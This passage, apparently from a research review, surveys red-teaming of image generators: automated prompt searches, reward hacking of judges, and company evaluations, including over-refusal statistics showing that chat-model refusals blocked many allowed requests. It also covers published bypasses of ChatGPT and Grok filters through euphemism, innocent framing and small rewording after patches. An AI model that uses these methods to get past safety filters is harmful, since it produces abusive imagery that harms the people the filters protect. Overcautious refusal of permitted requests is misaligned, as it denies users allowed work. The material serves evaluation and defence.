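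$$R_{\text{bypass}} = R_{\text{tox}} \times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if every filter passes the prompt and picture}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A prompt receives almost no reward if the resulting picture is harmless, however easily it gets through the filter. The program also rewards clean wording and variety in words, meaning and pictures. It measures variety by comparing each new prompt only with recent ones, because penalising resemblance to all earlier prompts would force it to abandon methods that still worked.

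The finished prompts were then tested on three commercial services with undisclosed filters, with one picture per prompt. On the three services, 70%, 30% and 47% of the nudity prompts got past the filters and produced a picture above the harm threshold. Training against a combination of known filters produced prompts that also worked on unknown ones. These rates come from automatic judges, so the true rates may be lower.

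### Do these programs keep a test set current?

A program that can search again on every new version solves the main problem with fixed sets, but its search method can become outdated. ART learned from prompts that people wrote for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and its writer model doesn't learn from later searches. ICER keeps learning, but the memory it builds while searching version 1 helps it search version 2. To compare the versions fairly, testers would have to start both searches with the same memory.

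The choice of seed prompts can matter more than the search. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the program from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* and found that its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined fragments of human-written seeds. With simpler seeds, it had no successes. A program like this can produce thousands of new prompts without testing many new ideas. ADVPIE's harmless seeds don't give away a working attack, but somebody chose its 11 categories, and the search isn't designed to look for harms outside them.

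The loop also needs some early successes to learn from. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that prompt-writing programs trained against a lenient filter failed completely when the researchers tightened its threshold, and that training directly against the strict version produced too few successes for the programs to start learning. A score of zero may therefore mean that the system is safe, or only that the program never had a first success to learn from. Graded scores help because a program can learn from a picture that is nearly forbidden.

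Searches can require thousands of prompts and many hours. In 2,000 rounds with five candidates each, ICER generated about 10,000 prompts to find working versions of roughly 82 AdvUnlearn prompts, or more than 120 candidates per success. At a hypothetical price of five cents per picture, each success would cost at least six dollars. ADVPIE's main test required 6,600 rounds and 19,800 pictures per model. Each round took about 20 seconds before any pictures were generated, which adds up to about 37 hours if the rounds run one after another. GenBreak avoids most charges by training on a public model, but it then depends on the resulting prompts also working on the target model.

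The number of rounds a program runs also affects its success rate. When Chin and colleagues let ICER continue until 300 rounds in a row had produced nothing new, its success rate on AdvUnlearn rose from 17.6% to 27.3%. In a longer test, ADVPIE's success rate kept rising for about 250 rounds, but its main results come from only 20 rounds. Whoever maintains a test set should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance and publish it with the score.

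### When the search fools the judge

Reward hacking means that a program earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, if the judge identifies cats by their pointed ears, prompts for foxes and owls with ear tufts may also score well, and the writer may produce only those for the rest of the run. The reported success rate then rises even though no cat images have passed the filter.

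Ordinary judging errors add some false successes to a test. A search makes this worse because it selects for high scores, including mistaken ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that programs rewarded by the nudity detector NudeNet improved their scores without a matching increase in real violations. Even a judge that is accurate on typical pictures can fail, because the search will concentrate on the unusual ones that the judge gets wrong.

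Mehrabi and colleagues reversed 20% of the judge's verdicts at random, and FLIRT's scoring rule still reached 77.6%. But random errors are easier to withstand than consistent ones. Repeating a prompt that was misjudged by chance won't reliably earn the same reward, whereas a judge that always mistakes foxes for cats gives the program an error it can exploit repeatedly.

Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by averaging the scores from several detectors, so that a prompt has to fool more than one of them to earn a high score. This should help unless the detectors share a weakness. Testers can also score the final prompts with a judge that wasn't used in the search, and have people check a sample. If scores improve steadily under the search's own judge but not under the second one, the program is probably exploiting a flaw in the first.

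### Using the prompts to improve filters

Once people have confirmed that the pictures break the rules, a company can add the prompts and pictures to a filter's training data. Variety is important because a filter trained on 900 copies of the same trick will learn only that trick. The training data also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, or the filter will learn to block harmless requests, such as one for a saucer of milk. For implicitly adversarial prompts, it may be better to retrain the image check or the image model, since the words are often innocent.

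*ART* and *GenBreak* both recommend using their results to strengthen defences, but the main experiments with FLIRT, ART and ADVPIE measure attacks and don't retrain a filter. The best evidence that training on adversarial prompts helps is indirect. It comes from AdvUnlearn, which used such prompts during concept erasure and was the hardest of ICER's six targets to break. ICER succeeded on 17.6% of the nudity prompts against AdvUnlearn and on 29.6% to 57.4% against the other five targets. For violence, the rates were 23.3% against AdvUnlearn and 42.8% to 61.7% against the others.

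AdvUnlearn also retrains the text encoder, unlike most of the other defences, so the adversarial prompts may not fully explain its results. Receler, another of the six that used adversarial training, came second on violence but only third on nudity. AdvUnlearn's training prompts came from a search that used the model's internal parameters, so its result doesn't show that prompts from a black-box program would work as well.

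A direct test would retrain one filter with the prompts the search found and an identical filter without them, then run the same new search against both. The testers would also need to count how many harmless requests each filter blocked, since a filter that refuses everything would block every adversarial prompt too.

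## 2025 and 2026: how companies test an image generator before and after release

In March 2025, OpenAI released the image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the results of its tests for forbidden pictures and wrongful refusals. The company published similar reports on ChatGPT Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6 in 2026.

### Forbidden pictures and wrongful refusals

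GPT-4o's chat model could decline to call the image generator. If it called the generator, classifiers could still block the text or any uploaded picture before image generation began. The finished picture then had to pass classifiers for child abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to apply OpenAI's written rules to text and pictures.

OpenAI took its test cases from three sources. Vetted outsiders attacked the system by hand, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also generated thousands of artificial conversations, some with uploaded pictures, to test each part of its rules. The remaining cases were written prompts meant to resemble real use.

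Each set produced two scores. "Not unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system made nothing that broke the rules. "Not over-refused" is the share in which it didn't refuse a request that the rules allow. OpenAI first ran the tests with only the filters that run before and after the image is drawn, then ran them again with the chat model's refusals added.

| Test cases | Not unsafe: filters only | Not unsafe: with chat refusals | Not over-refused: filters only | Not over-refused: with chat refusals |
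|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by people | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Artificial conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Resembling real use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the artificial conversations, the chat model's refusals prevented six forbidden pictures per 1,000 cases and added 69 wrongful refusals. On the attacks by people, they prevented 16 forbidden pictures per 1,000 and added 85 wrongful refusals. The filters had already stopped most of the forbidden pictures, so there were few left for the chat model to prevent, but it could still wrongly refuse any allowed request.

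These are rates per 1,000 cases counted, and the two measures are probably calculated from different sets of cases. For instance, OpenAI reports a "not unsafe" score of 0.971 on 364 human-written cases about erotic content. That score can't be a share of all 364, because 353 successes would give 0.970 and 354 would give 0.973. Perhaps each measure leaves out cases where it doesn't apply.

The effect of the extra refusals also depends on how often people ask for forbidden pictures. Suppose a service that forbids pictures of cats receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are for cats, and that the "not unsafe" rates in the bottom row of the table apply to the cat requests and the "not over-refused" rates to the others. The chat model's refusals would then reduce the expected number of cat pictures from 7.1 to 6.8 and raise the number of wrongful refusals from about 40 to 69, which is roughly 100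 more wrongful refusals for each cat picture prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the picture is, and a company could reasonably accept it for some subjects and not for others. Both differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance, and readers can't check because OpenAI doesn't give the size of this set.

Forbidden pictures got through more often on the prompts resembling real use (7.1% with filters only) than on the deliberate attacks (4.5%). OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The realistic set may have contained more borderline requests, or the filters may have worked better against the red teamers' methods. OpenAI chose the realistic prompts from across its safety categories, so 7.1% isn't the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules.

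Saving the red teamers' conversations turned a search for new attacks into a fixed set of prompts. A person attacking a chatbot bases each request on its last answer, and might ask for the furry thing behind the table leg to come forward. If a later version doesn't draw a furry thing, the saved request makes no sense, and testers can learn little from its failure about what the same person would have tried next.

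OpenAI had also changed its rules on public figures. It had tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, but it let GPT-4o draw adult public figures unless they opted out or the picture broke another rule. Many of the 500 public-figure prompts used to test DALL·E 3 would therefore no longer have counted as attacks.

### What OpenAI scored in 2026

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, safety classifiers checked each request before it reached the image generator. A reasoning monitor then checked all the text and pictures going into the generator, as well as the finished picture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that version describes tests using prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures across all the company's categories. OpenAI generated the pictures first and then worked out which check would have caught each bad one, so it could report a separate detection rate for each check.

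The same report shows why such rates must be interpreted carefully. The product's "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before drawing, made forbidden pictures in 6.7% of attempts, against 22.0% for the ordinary mode. OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. The prompt check recognised only 47.8% of the prompts behind thinking mode's forbidden pictures, compared with 77.2% in ordinary mode, but probably not because the check had got worse. If thinking mode made the most obvious requests harmless, the prompts behind the remaining forbidden pictures would have been harder to recognise.

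In September 2026, OpenAI described the first layer for version 2.5 as policy checks by a language model. It also listed a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts, aimed at malicious edits. If a filter banned cats, for example, a photograph of an empty sofa and the prompt "add the animal from my last message" could each look harmless alone but produce a cat together.

In the September results, each prompt led to a safe picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that the checks would have missed. Of the sexual prompts, 10.4% led to a safe picture and 89.1% to a block, whereas 90.4% of the political prompts led to a safe picture. Protection against sexual pictures therefore depends almost entirely on the checks.

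Every block counts as a success in these tests, even if the picture would have been harmless. Neither the April nor the September report gives an over-refusal rate, so we can't tell whether the filters of 2026 refuse more or fewer allowed requests than those of 2025. In April, the judge found 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures harmless, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the checks would have blocked. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because refusing a deliberate attack isn't necessarily a mistake.

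Both reports also describe tests for harmful instructions, which a model could produce if it draws accurate diagrams and legible text. OpenAI asked version 2.0 for pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances and had a bioweapons expert assess them. The expert found a few accurate enough that they might help, so OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards and tested the monitor on 772 pictures of this kind. For version 2.5, the company took questions from its tests of language models, had the image model write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and graded only the answer. An ordinary image classifier could not judge the results of either test, because the danger depends on whether the information is correct rather than on how shocking the picture looks.

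### Whether the prompts stayed the same

OpenAI has published two scores for version 2.0. In April, forbidden pictures got past the checks on 0.87% of attempts (27 of 3,112). In September, when OpenAI tested version 2.0 again as a baseline for 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. If the September test was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide.

The failure rate rose from 0.87% for version 2.0 in April to 1.09% for version 2.5 in September, but that doesn't mean the product got worse. The prompts, the judge or the filters around the model may have changed, but OpenAI doesn't specify. The September prompts included jailbreak attempts and requests based on images, which the April report doesn't mention. However, the three overall rates in September would fit a set of 3,112 prompts, with 34, 44 and 51 failures, so OpenAI may have kept the April set and graded it more strictly.

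The 2025 scores are even less comparable with those of 2026, so the 0.971 from 2025 can't fairly be compared with the 99.1% of safe results in April 2026. The 2025 scores came from conversations as well as single prompts, under different rules, and OpenAI used three separate sets. Readers can still use the table above to compare the filters with and without the chat model, because the cases are the same.

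The September report does allow a comparison of versions 2.0 and 2.5, because OpenAI gave both the same prompts. It used McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt that had the same result on both systems. If $b$ prompts failed only on the old version and $c$ only on the new one, the test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. When $b$ and $c$ differ, the probability is

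$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

The fall in the rate of forbidden sexual pictures shown, from 2.07% to 0.52%, could reflect only three fewer failures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts per category, but the smallest set that fits these percentages has 193 prompts, with four failures on the old version and one on the new. In the most favourable case, three prompts failed only on the old version and none only on the new one. This gives a $p$ of 0.25, meaning that if the two versions were equally safe, three such prompts would all favour the same version a quarter of the time. Similarly, the fall for extremism from 2.56% to zero could be a single prompt out of 39, and the rise for wrongdoing from 2.45% to 2.86% could be one extra failure out of 245.

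OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in forbidden pictures shown for any category. The overall share of safe pictures rose significantly, from 75.2% to 77.0%, and the share of blocks fell by a matching amount. Version 2.5 seems to need its filters slightly less often on these prompts.

### From live use to new tests

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, eight weeks after 2.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The new version can also make GIFs, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Testing one still picture per prompt would not be enough for GIFs, because prohibited content might appear in only a few frames.

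By then, people were making 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products. If one picture in a million broke the rules and got through, that would be 4,000 a week, more than the number of prompts in the April test. A company with this much traffic can learn a lot from monitoring how people use its products.

In its 2026 reports, OpenAI says it has replaced "raw taxonomy-matching" with an evaluation of the real risk of harmful output, and expanded its monitoring both while people use the product and afterwards. It gives no example of the new approach. Suppose a service forbids cat pictures because swindlers use them in fake lost-pet notices. Matching against a list of subjects would count a cartoon cat on a cereal box as a violation. A judge assessing the risk of harm would ignore the cartoon but count a realistic photograph of a particular cat with a collar.

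This should make the score more relevant to actual harm. GPT-4o's rules already required some judgement, because they allowed hateful symbols in educational or critical settings. But the judge now has to guess how somebody might use a picture, and people will disagree about that more often than about what it shows. Outsiders can't check those judgements without the pictures. Scores from before and after the change also aren't comparable.

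OpenAI says it monitors use with both human review and classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. For biological misuse, it also examines conversations afterwards, using the image monitor's results as one signal, and sometimes suspends accounts.

A reviewer who finds a forbidden picture can trace it back to the prompt, remove personal details and run the prompt several times on the current version of the generator. If the prompt repeatedly produces forbidden pictures, the reviewer can add it to the next test set. Such prompts show what people are trying now, so testers don't have to guess which attacks are realistic. OpenAI's image reports don't say that it builds its test sets this way, although its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on text models, includes a test on "cases flagged by users". Security researchers supply other cases. The security firm Mindgard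 disclosed *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) to OpenAI three weeks before publishing it.

The weakness of this method is that monitoring finds mostly what the monitor already recognises. Users may report a disturbing picture that they didn't want, but an abuser has no reason to report a success. A company therefore needs to look at some pictures that nothing flagged. Purely random checks are inefficient when violations are rare, so reviewers can examine suspicious pictures more often and correct for this afterwards. If $q_i$ is the chance that picture $i$ is selected for review and $J_i$ is 1 when it breaks the rules, then the estimated total number of violations is

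$$\hat V = \sum_{i \in S}\frac{J_i}{q_i},$$

where $S$ is the set of pictures reviewed. Suppose a service makes a million pictures and its monitor gives 1,000 of them a high score. Reviewers check all 1,000, plus one in 100 of the rest. They find 300 cats in the first group and three in the second. Each of those three stands for about 100 others, so the estimated total is 600, half of them missed by the monitor. With only three finds, the estimate is rough. But the three prompts behind them are worth more to the testers than the other 300, because they reveal a gap that the monitor can't find by itself.

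### Private and public test sets

OpenAI publishes its scores but not the test prompts. Other companies therefore can't train on the prompts, but OpenAI can still adjust its own filters until they pass. Amazon's private benchmarks for its Nova models have the same limitation. A private test set is independent evidence only if someone other than the developer holds it.

Public test sets can be used to compare companies' models. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives results on T2ISafety, a public benchmark, for Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Google's model achieved a "safe rate" of 52% and ByteDance's 40%, and both did badly on violent and disturbing content. Both rates are far below OpenAI's 99.1%, but the prompts and judges were different, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's product is safer. Running OpenAI's model on T2ISafety with the same judge would be a fairer test.

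XSafeAI also reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a prompt and draw something milder, much as OpenAI's thinking mode does. It says Seedream tends either to block the request or, when an attack gets past its filters, to produce a highly toxic or disturbing picture. If cats were forbidden, Nano Banana Pro might accept a request for a cat in a kitchen but draw only the kitchen. Counting the prompts that get through would therefore make it look less safe than it is.

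Public sets of test prompts are better for comparing products because anyone can check them, but developers can also train on them. An outside organisation with a private set and a budget to search for new adversarial prompts could better test a company's claims about a new release. It would still need to publish some retired prompts, with the ratings of the pictures they produced, so that others could check its judgments.

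### Pictures that testers may not make

Every attack success rate cited so far depends on generating images and judging them. Testing this way for sexual images of children is unacceptable and often unlawful. AI Productivity, reporting on OpenAI's child safety plans, notes that such synthetic images are illegal even when they involve no real victim. A company's good intentions don't make the images harmless either.

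An audit can instead stop before the image generator. The auditor sends test requests through the chat model and prompt filters with drawing switched off, and records only whether each request would have gone ahead. If 990 of 1,000 requests stop there, at most 1% could have produced a forbidden picture. The true rate may be lower, because the generator might have drawn something harmless or the final check might have blocked the result. Using the notation from the first section, with $F$ for the prompt filter,

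$$\text{ASR} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-F(x_i)\big].$$

This is the bypass rate, which is a poor substitute for ASR elsewhere but is useful here because it can't be lower than the true ASR for the requests tested. This upper limit applies only to those requests, and if half of them pass, the auditor has learned very little about what the model would draw. If the filter sometimes changes its verdict on the same request, the auditor also has to try each request several times.

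Auditors can test other parts of the system on lawful pictures. OpenAI didn't allow GPT-4o users to edit uploaded pictures of photorealistic children, so it built a classifier to detect them. It tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 pictures of adults and children, some photorealistic and some not. The classifier detected 97% of the photorealistic children, and 80% of the pictures it flagged did show photorealistic children. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

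Parts that test well separately may not work well together. Suppose one classifier recognises 97% of children and another recognises 95% of sexual pictures. If those rates held for pictures that combined the two subjects, both classifiers would succeed on at least 92% of them, since their errors add up to at most 8%. But the classifiers learned the subjects separately, and testers can't use lawful pictures to check whether the rates hold for the combination.

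A classifier's results in live use can also differ greatly from its test results. About 28% of the pictures in OpenAI's test showed photorealistic children, and the figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 9% of the others. If only 1% of real uploads showed a child and the error rates stayed the same, about one in ten flagged pictures would be flagged correctly, compared with eight in ten in the test. The false-alarm rate might well be lower on real uploads, since many would be landscapes or screenshots, which are unlikely to be mistaken for pictures of children.

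In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The card has separate sections on offline testing, live use, trials by partners, and how to interpret the share of correct detections in live use. Evaluations like these can measure how well a classifier recognises existing abusive images without anyone making new ones, but they can't establish whether an image generator can produce such images.

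## 2025 and 2026: everyday-language attacks, patches and repeated bypasses

OpenAI asks vetted outsiders to attack its image generators before release, but afterwards anyone with an account can try. In 2023, volunteers in Adversarial Nibbler found harmless-looking substitutes for forbidden subjects by hand. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, July 2025) argues that people with no technical skill can get past the safeguards of both chatbots and image generators using only ordinary language. It divides attacks on image generators into those that disguise the forbidden part of a request and those that spread the request over a conversation in which each message looks harmless.

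Mustafa and colleagues describe a metaphor-based attack, published by another group in 2025, in which GPT-3.5 generates euphemisms for the forbidden parts of a prompt. If a service forbade cats, for instance, the model might produce "the little tiger of the hearth".

Posing as an expert had once worked on chatbots, but the researchers found that by July 2025 it no longer got past the most recent models. Companies can therefore sometimes block a whole approach, not just a single wording.

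### Handwritten prompts on four products

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026), from the same group, measured how often such prompts succeed. The researchers wrote prompts in five styles, all of which present a forbidden subject in an innocent context. For example, if a service banned images of cats, a user might ask for a carpet advertisement and mention the pet asleep on the rug. The researchers made 150 attempts in each style on the public versions of four products, with default safety settings. The last column averages the success rates for the five styles.

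| Product | Lowest rate for any style | Highest rate for any style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 50.0% | 71.3% | 58.7% |
| OpenAI's Sora | 49.3% | 74.0% | 61.4% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok | 54.0% | 73.7% | 63.3% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 51.3% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

The same style came first on all four products. The products' averages are within about five percentage points of each other. With 750 attempts per product, chance could produce a spread close to that, so the table is weak evidence that any product is safer than the others.

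It is also unclear who judged the pictures. Mustafa and colleagues write that they relied on existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection", but they don't specify which they used for the products' pictures. Four of the 20 rates behind the table can't come from 150 attempts that each either succeeded or failed. Grok's 63.00% for one style, for example, would require 94.5 successes. Half a success could come from averaging two judges' verdicts or from a mistake.

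According to the paper, services typically block direct requests for the same pictures, but it gives no blocking rate, so we can't tell how much the innocent context helped the attacks. The context can also make a picture acceptable. If a service allows cats in veterinary leaflets, a leaflet showing a cat isn't a successful attack, whatever the tester intended.

The paper's headline figure, an ASR of up to 74.47%, doesn't come from any of these products. It comes from a comparison with six automatic attacks on an early version of Stable Diffusion, using prompts based on I2P and counting a prompt as a success if at least one of four pictures succeeded. The 74.47% is the best style's score according to Q16, one of three automatic judges. Averaged over all three judges, the handwritten styles scored between 46% and 72%. SneakyPrompt scored 38%, Ring-A-Bell 51%, MMA-Diffusion 78%, and PLA, the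 strongest of the automatic attacks, 87%. (The averages printed in the paper for the handwritten styles are up to 10 points lower than its results for the separate judges imply.)

A person writing ordinary sentences could therefore do better than some search programs, at least on a model from 2022. But one of the three judges was Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which in normal use would have blocked every picture it counted as a success. If the researchers used it only as a judge, as seems likely, the comparison measures how often a wording produces forbidden pictures, not how often it gets them past a filter.

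Making more pictures per prompt helped some styles more than others. According to the safety checker, the best style succeeded on 59% of prompts with one picture each and 74% with four. If every prompt had the same chance of success with each picture, four pictures would have raised the rate to about 97%, so some prompts probably worked almost every time and others almost never. The weakest style rose from 18% to 58%, roughly what equal chances would produce. Four pictures in the weakest style therefore worked about as well as one in the best.

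### Mindgard's two findings about ChatGPT

A test like this records how products behaved at one time. Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI products, followed what happened after it reported a bypass. It made two separate findings about pictures from ChatGPT in 2026, which some press accounts confuse.

Mindgard made the first finding on 1 January, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February. It was about sexualised pictures of fictional and real people. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard adjusted the prompt and still got concerning pictures.

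The second finding began with a prompt that had gone viral because it made ChatGPT draw uncanny pictures. Mindgard says in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that it audited this prompt in early May. After Mindgard changed a word or two, ChatGPT produced graphic scenes of violence and sexual abuse, although the prompt named no harmful content.

Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, Mindgard received an automated reply, and the prompt later appeared to be blocked, but small changes to the wording got around the block. The BBC then contacted OpenAI, which said it had investigated and added protections against similar requests.

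The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) summarised the BBC's report on 18 June. The next day, TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) mentioned OpenAI's new measures and the researchers' claim that small changes could still produce disturbing pictures. On 14 July, almost four weeks after the measures became public, Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for "a satisfactory fix" and that a follow-up audit had produced the same behaviour with a minor variation of the prompt. Mindgard gives no date for this audit, which may be the source of the claim reported in June.

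Malwarebytes gives a different order of events, dating Mindgard's post to 22 June and placing OpenAI's answer to the BBC after it, but TechCentral.ie had already reported that answer on 19 June. CybersecAsia connects the viral prompt with disclosures in January, which fit the first finding. CybersecAsia and The News International both name GPT-5.4 as the system that failed, but GPT-5.4 was ChatGPT's language model. The pictures probably came from ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI had introduced in April.

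### The same prompt on Grok

On 11 June, a week before the press coverage, Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok. It wrote to the company's safety address the next day and again received an automated reply. It published the finding on 14 July and says the prompt and its variations work on several other models, which it doesn't name.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a video showed the prompt still working on Grok the weekend before publication. When Axios tried it, Grok refused repeatedly. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be accurate. If a prompt works on one try in ten, five tries in a row will all fail 59% of the time. SpaceXAI could also have blocked the prompt between the video and Axios's test.

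The prompt Mindgard used on both ChatGPT and Grok didn't describe a forbidden scene, so each model supplied its own content. Mindgard says ChatGPT's pictures resembled leaked crime-scene photographs, while Grok's were closer to horror films and men's magazines. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that different training material could explain this. That is plausible, but nobody outside the two companies can check the training data.

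OpenAI's patches protected only OpenAI's product. Rando and colleagues had asked in 2022 for a public register of filter failures, and one that also alerted other companies privately might have helped. Without it, whoever finds a bypass has to test and notify each company separately, while an abuser needs to find only one company that hasn't fixed it. In October 2026, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* reported another method that worked on image models from more than one company.

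### Blocking a wording and removing a weakness

A service that forbids images of cats can train its prompt filter to block the request for a farmhouse kitchen with a saucer of milk, along with close paraphrases. But a user who asks for a dairy with a bowl of cream may still get a cat. To fix this, the company would have to weaken the image model's association between cats and milk or detect the cat in the finished picture. Blocking the wording is a sensible first step because it is quicker.

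Mindgard believes that OpenAI took only this first step, adding "a pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's underlying tendency. Mindgard inferred this from the success of its small variations, without seeing OpenAI's filters. A partly successful attempt to retrain the model could have produced the same result. Testers could get better evidence by writing variations increasingly different from the original prompt and sending each one many times. If the original prompt fails but works again once a few words change, a filter on the wording is more likely. If the success rate falls for all the variations, including the most different ones, OpenAI has probably fixed something more general.

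OpenAI told the BBC that it has multiple layers of safeguards. In September, it kept the same basic safeguards for version 2.5, with checks before and after image generation.

When a prompt names no harmful content, the earlier checks have little to detect, so protection depends mostly on the check of the finished picture. In OpenAI's April test, that check alone missed about one in eight forbidden pictures. If it missed the same share of pictures like Mindgard's, and its errors were independent, a user whose prompts produced five forbidden pictures would have about an even chance of seeing at least one. The real share could be higher or lower, because the April test covered many kinds of harm.

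Checking the text and the picture together may help, because a harmless request that leads to a gruesome picture is suspicious. A filter that checks both was the hardest for CRACK to beat, and Mustafa and colleagues recommend consistency checks of this kind. They also suggest including low-effort prompts in red teaming, since these are closer than a search program's output to what ordinary users write.

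### How common the failures are

Mindgard's reports show that the bypasses existed, but not how often they worked. The company doesn't report how many times it sent each prompt, how many variations failed or what share of the pictures broke the rules. It also has a commercial reason to emphasise failures, since it sells independent red teaming and concludes from this case that organisations need it. None of this makes the findings false, and OpenAI took the second one seriously enough to add protections.

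The findings are also compatible with OpenAI's April test results, in which fewer than 1% of attempts got a forbidden picture past the checks. A test of thousands of prompts can give a low average even if one wording outside the test works most of the time. Once people share that wording online, the average is a poor predictor of how many of them will succeed with it.

Other tests of Grok did count successes. Malwarebytes cites reporters who got sexualised pictures from 45 of 55 prompts (82%) and, five days later, from 29 of 43 (67%), even when they told Grok that the people shown had not consented. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. Measuring a patch's effect this way would take a few hundred prompts before and after it, including new wordings written after the patch.

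## 2026: published attacks re-run on current image generators

Several research groups reported high success rates against DALL·E 3 between 2023 and 2026, but each used its own prompts, judge and counting method. In September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues re-ran some of these attacks and checked the results against human judgements. They also tested a new search program, RISE (Red-teaming via Iterative Strategy Evolution), on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. All four researchers work for White Circle, a company that sells AI safety tools and so benefits from evidence that existing safeguards fail.

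Most of the comparisons concern female nudity. All the services tested forbid it, and people agree about it more often than about violence or hate.

### Checking the judges against people

Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures as harmless or nearly harmless, borderline, or explicit. They counted only the explicit ones as violations and compared their labels with the verdicts of automatic judges.

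False alarms lower a judge's precision, the share of flagged pictures that break the rules. Missed violations lower its recall, the share of all violations that it flags. If a judge flags ten pictures as cats and six of them are cats, its precision is 0.6. If the collection contains twelve cats, its recall is 0.5, because it found six of the twelve.

The table gives results for two judges from earlier studies, NudeNet (a nudity detector) and InternVL2 (a general vision-language model). The third judge, which the researchers call their calibrated judge, is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed written criteria.

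| Judge | DALL·E 3: precision | DALL·E 3: recall | Nano Banana 2: precision | Nano Banana 2: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Calibrated Gemini | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

The DALL·E 3 set had 189 pictures, 53 of them explicit. The rates imply that NudeNet flagged about six pictures and caught four of the explicit ones. InternVL2 caught 42 but also flagged about 78 pictures that weren't explicit. Its precision was 0.35, slightly better than the 0.28 it would have had by flagging every picture. One of the detectors ART used flagged all or nearly all of the 189.

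These detectors would probably do better on ordinary pictures. The set came from attacks, so it contained many near misses, and the researchers deliberately included many pictures that Gemini had scored highly. Gemini also had an advantage because the researchers revised its criteria after reviewing its mistakes in pilot runs and chose its threshold using human labels. The older judges kept the thresholds from earlier papers.

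Even so, about a third of the DALL·E 3 pictures that Gemini flagged weren't explicit. Gemini scores each picture from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged any that scored 0.7 or higher. On a larger set of 582 pictures, raising the threshold to 0.8 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.84 to 0.39, so they kept 0.7 for guiding the search and had people check the results before reporting their main success rates.

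The judge doesn't have to be Gemini, since GPT-4.1-mini did about as well on the same 582 pictures and agreed with Gemini 84% of the time. But a larger or newer model can be a worse judge. GPT-4.1 refused to assess 242 of the pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected only 30% of the explicit ones at the 0.7 threshold.

### Zero successes on DALL·E 3

Before trying the old attacks on DALL·E 3, Kharlapenko and colleagues checked that their copies worked on the open models from the original papers. SneakyPrompt succeeded 100% of the time, as reported. PGJ (Perception-Guided Jailbreak), which has a language model rewrite the forbidden request, succeeded 96% of the time, against a reported 100%. MACPrompt, which builds on Millière's macaronic prompts, succeeded 92% of the time, against a reported 96%.

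On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0%, both with their own judges and with human checking.

SneakyPrompt's result of zero successes is the most reliable, because the researchers had its official code. They had to rebuild MACPrompt from its description and start PGJ from different prompts, and they used a new language model for both because the original ones now refuse the task. If they tested all of SneakyPrompt's roughly 200 prompts on DALL·E 3 without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

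For DREAM, which learns a distribution of prompts, they tested 2,048 published prompts instead of repeating the training. DREAM had produced these against Stable Diffusion 1.5, half with a text filter and half with an image filter. According to Gemini, 0.8% succeeded on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. These results are weak evidence of how DREAM would do if someone trained it directly against DALL·E 3.

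### The same pictures under a different judge

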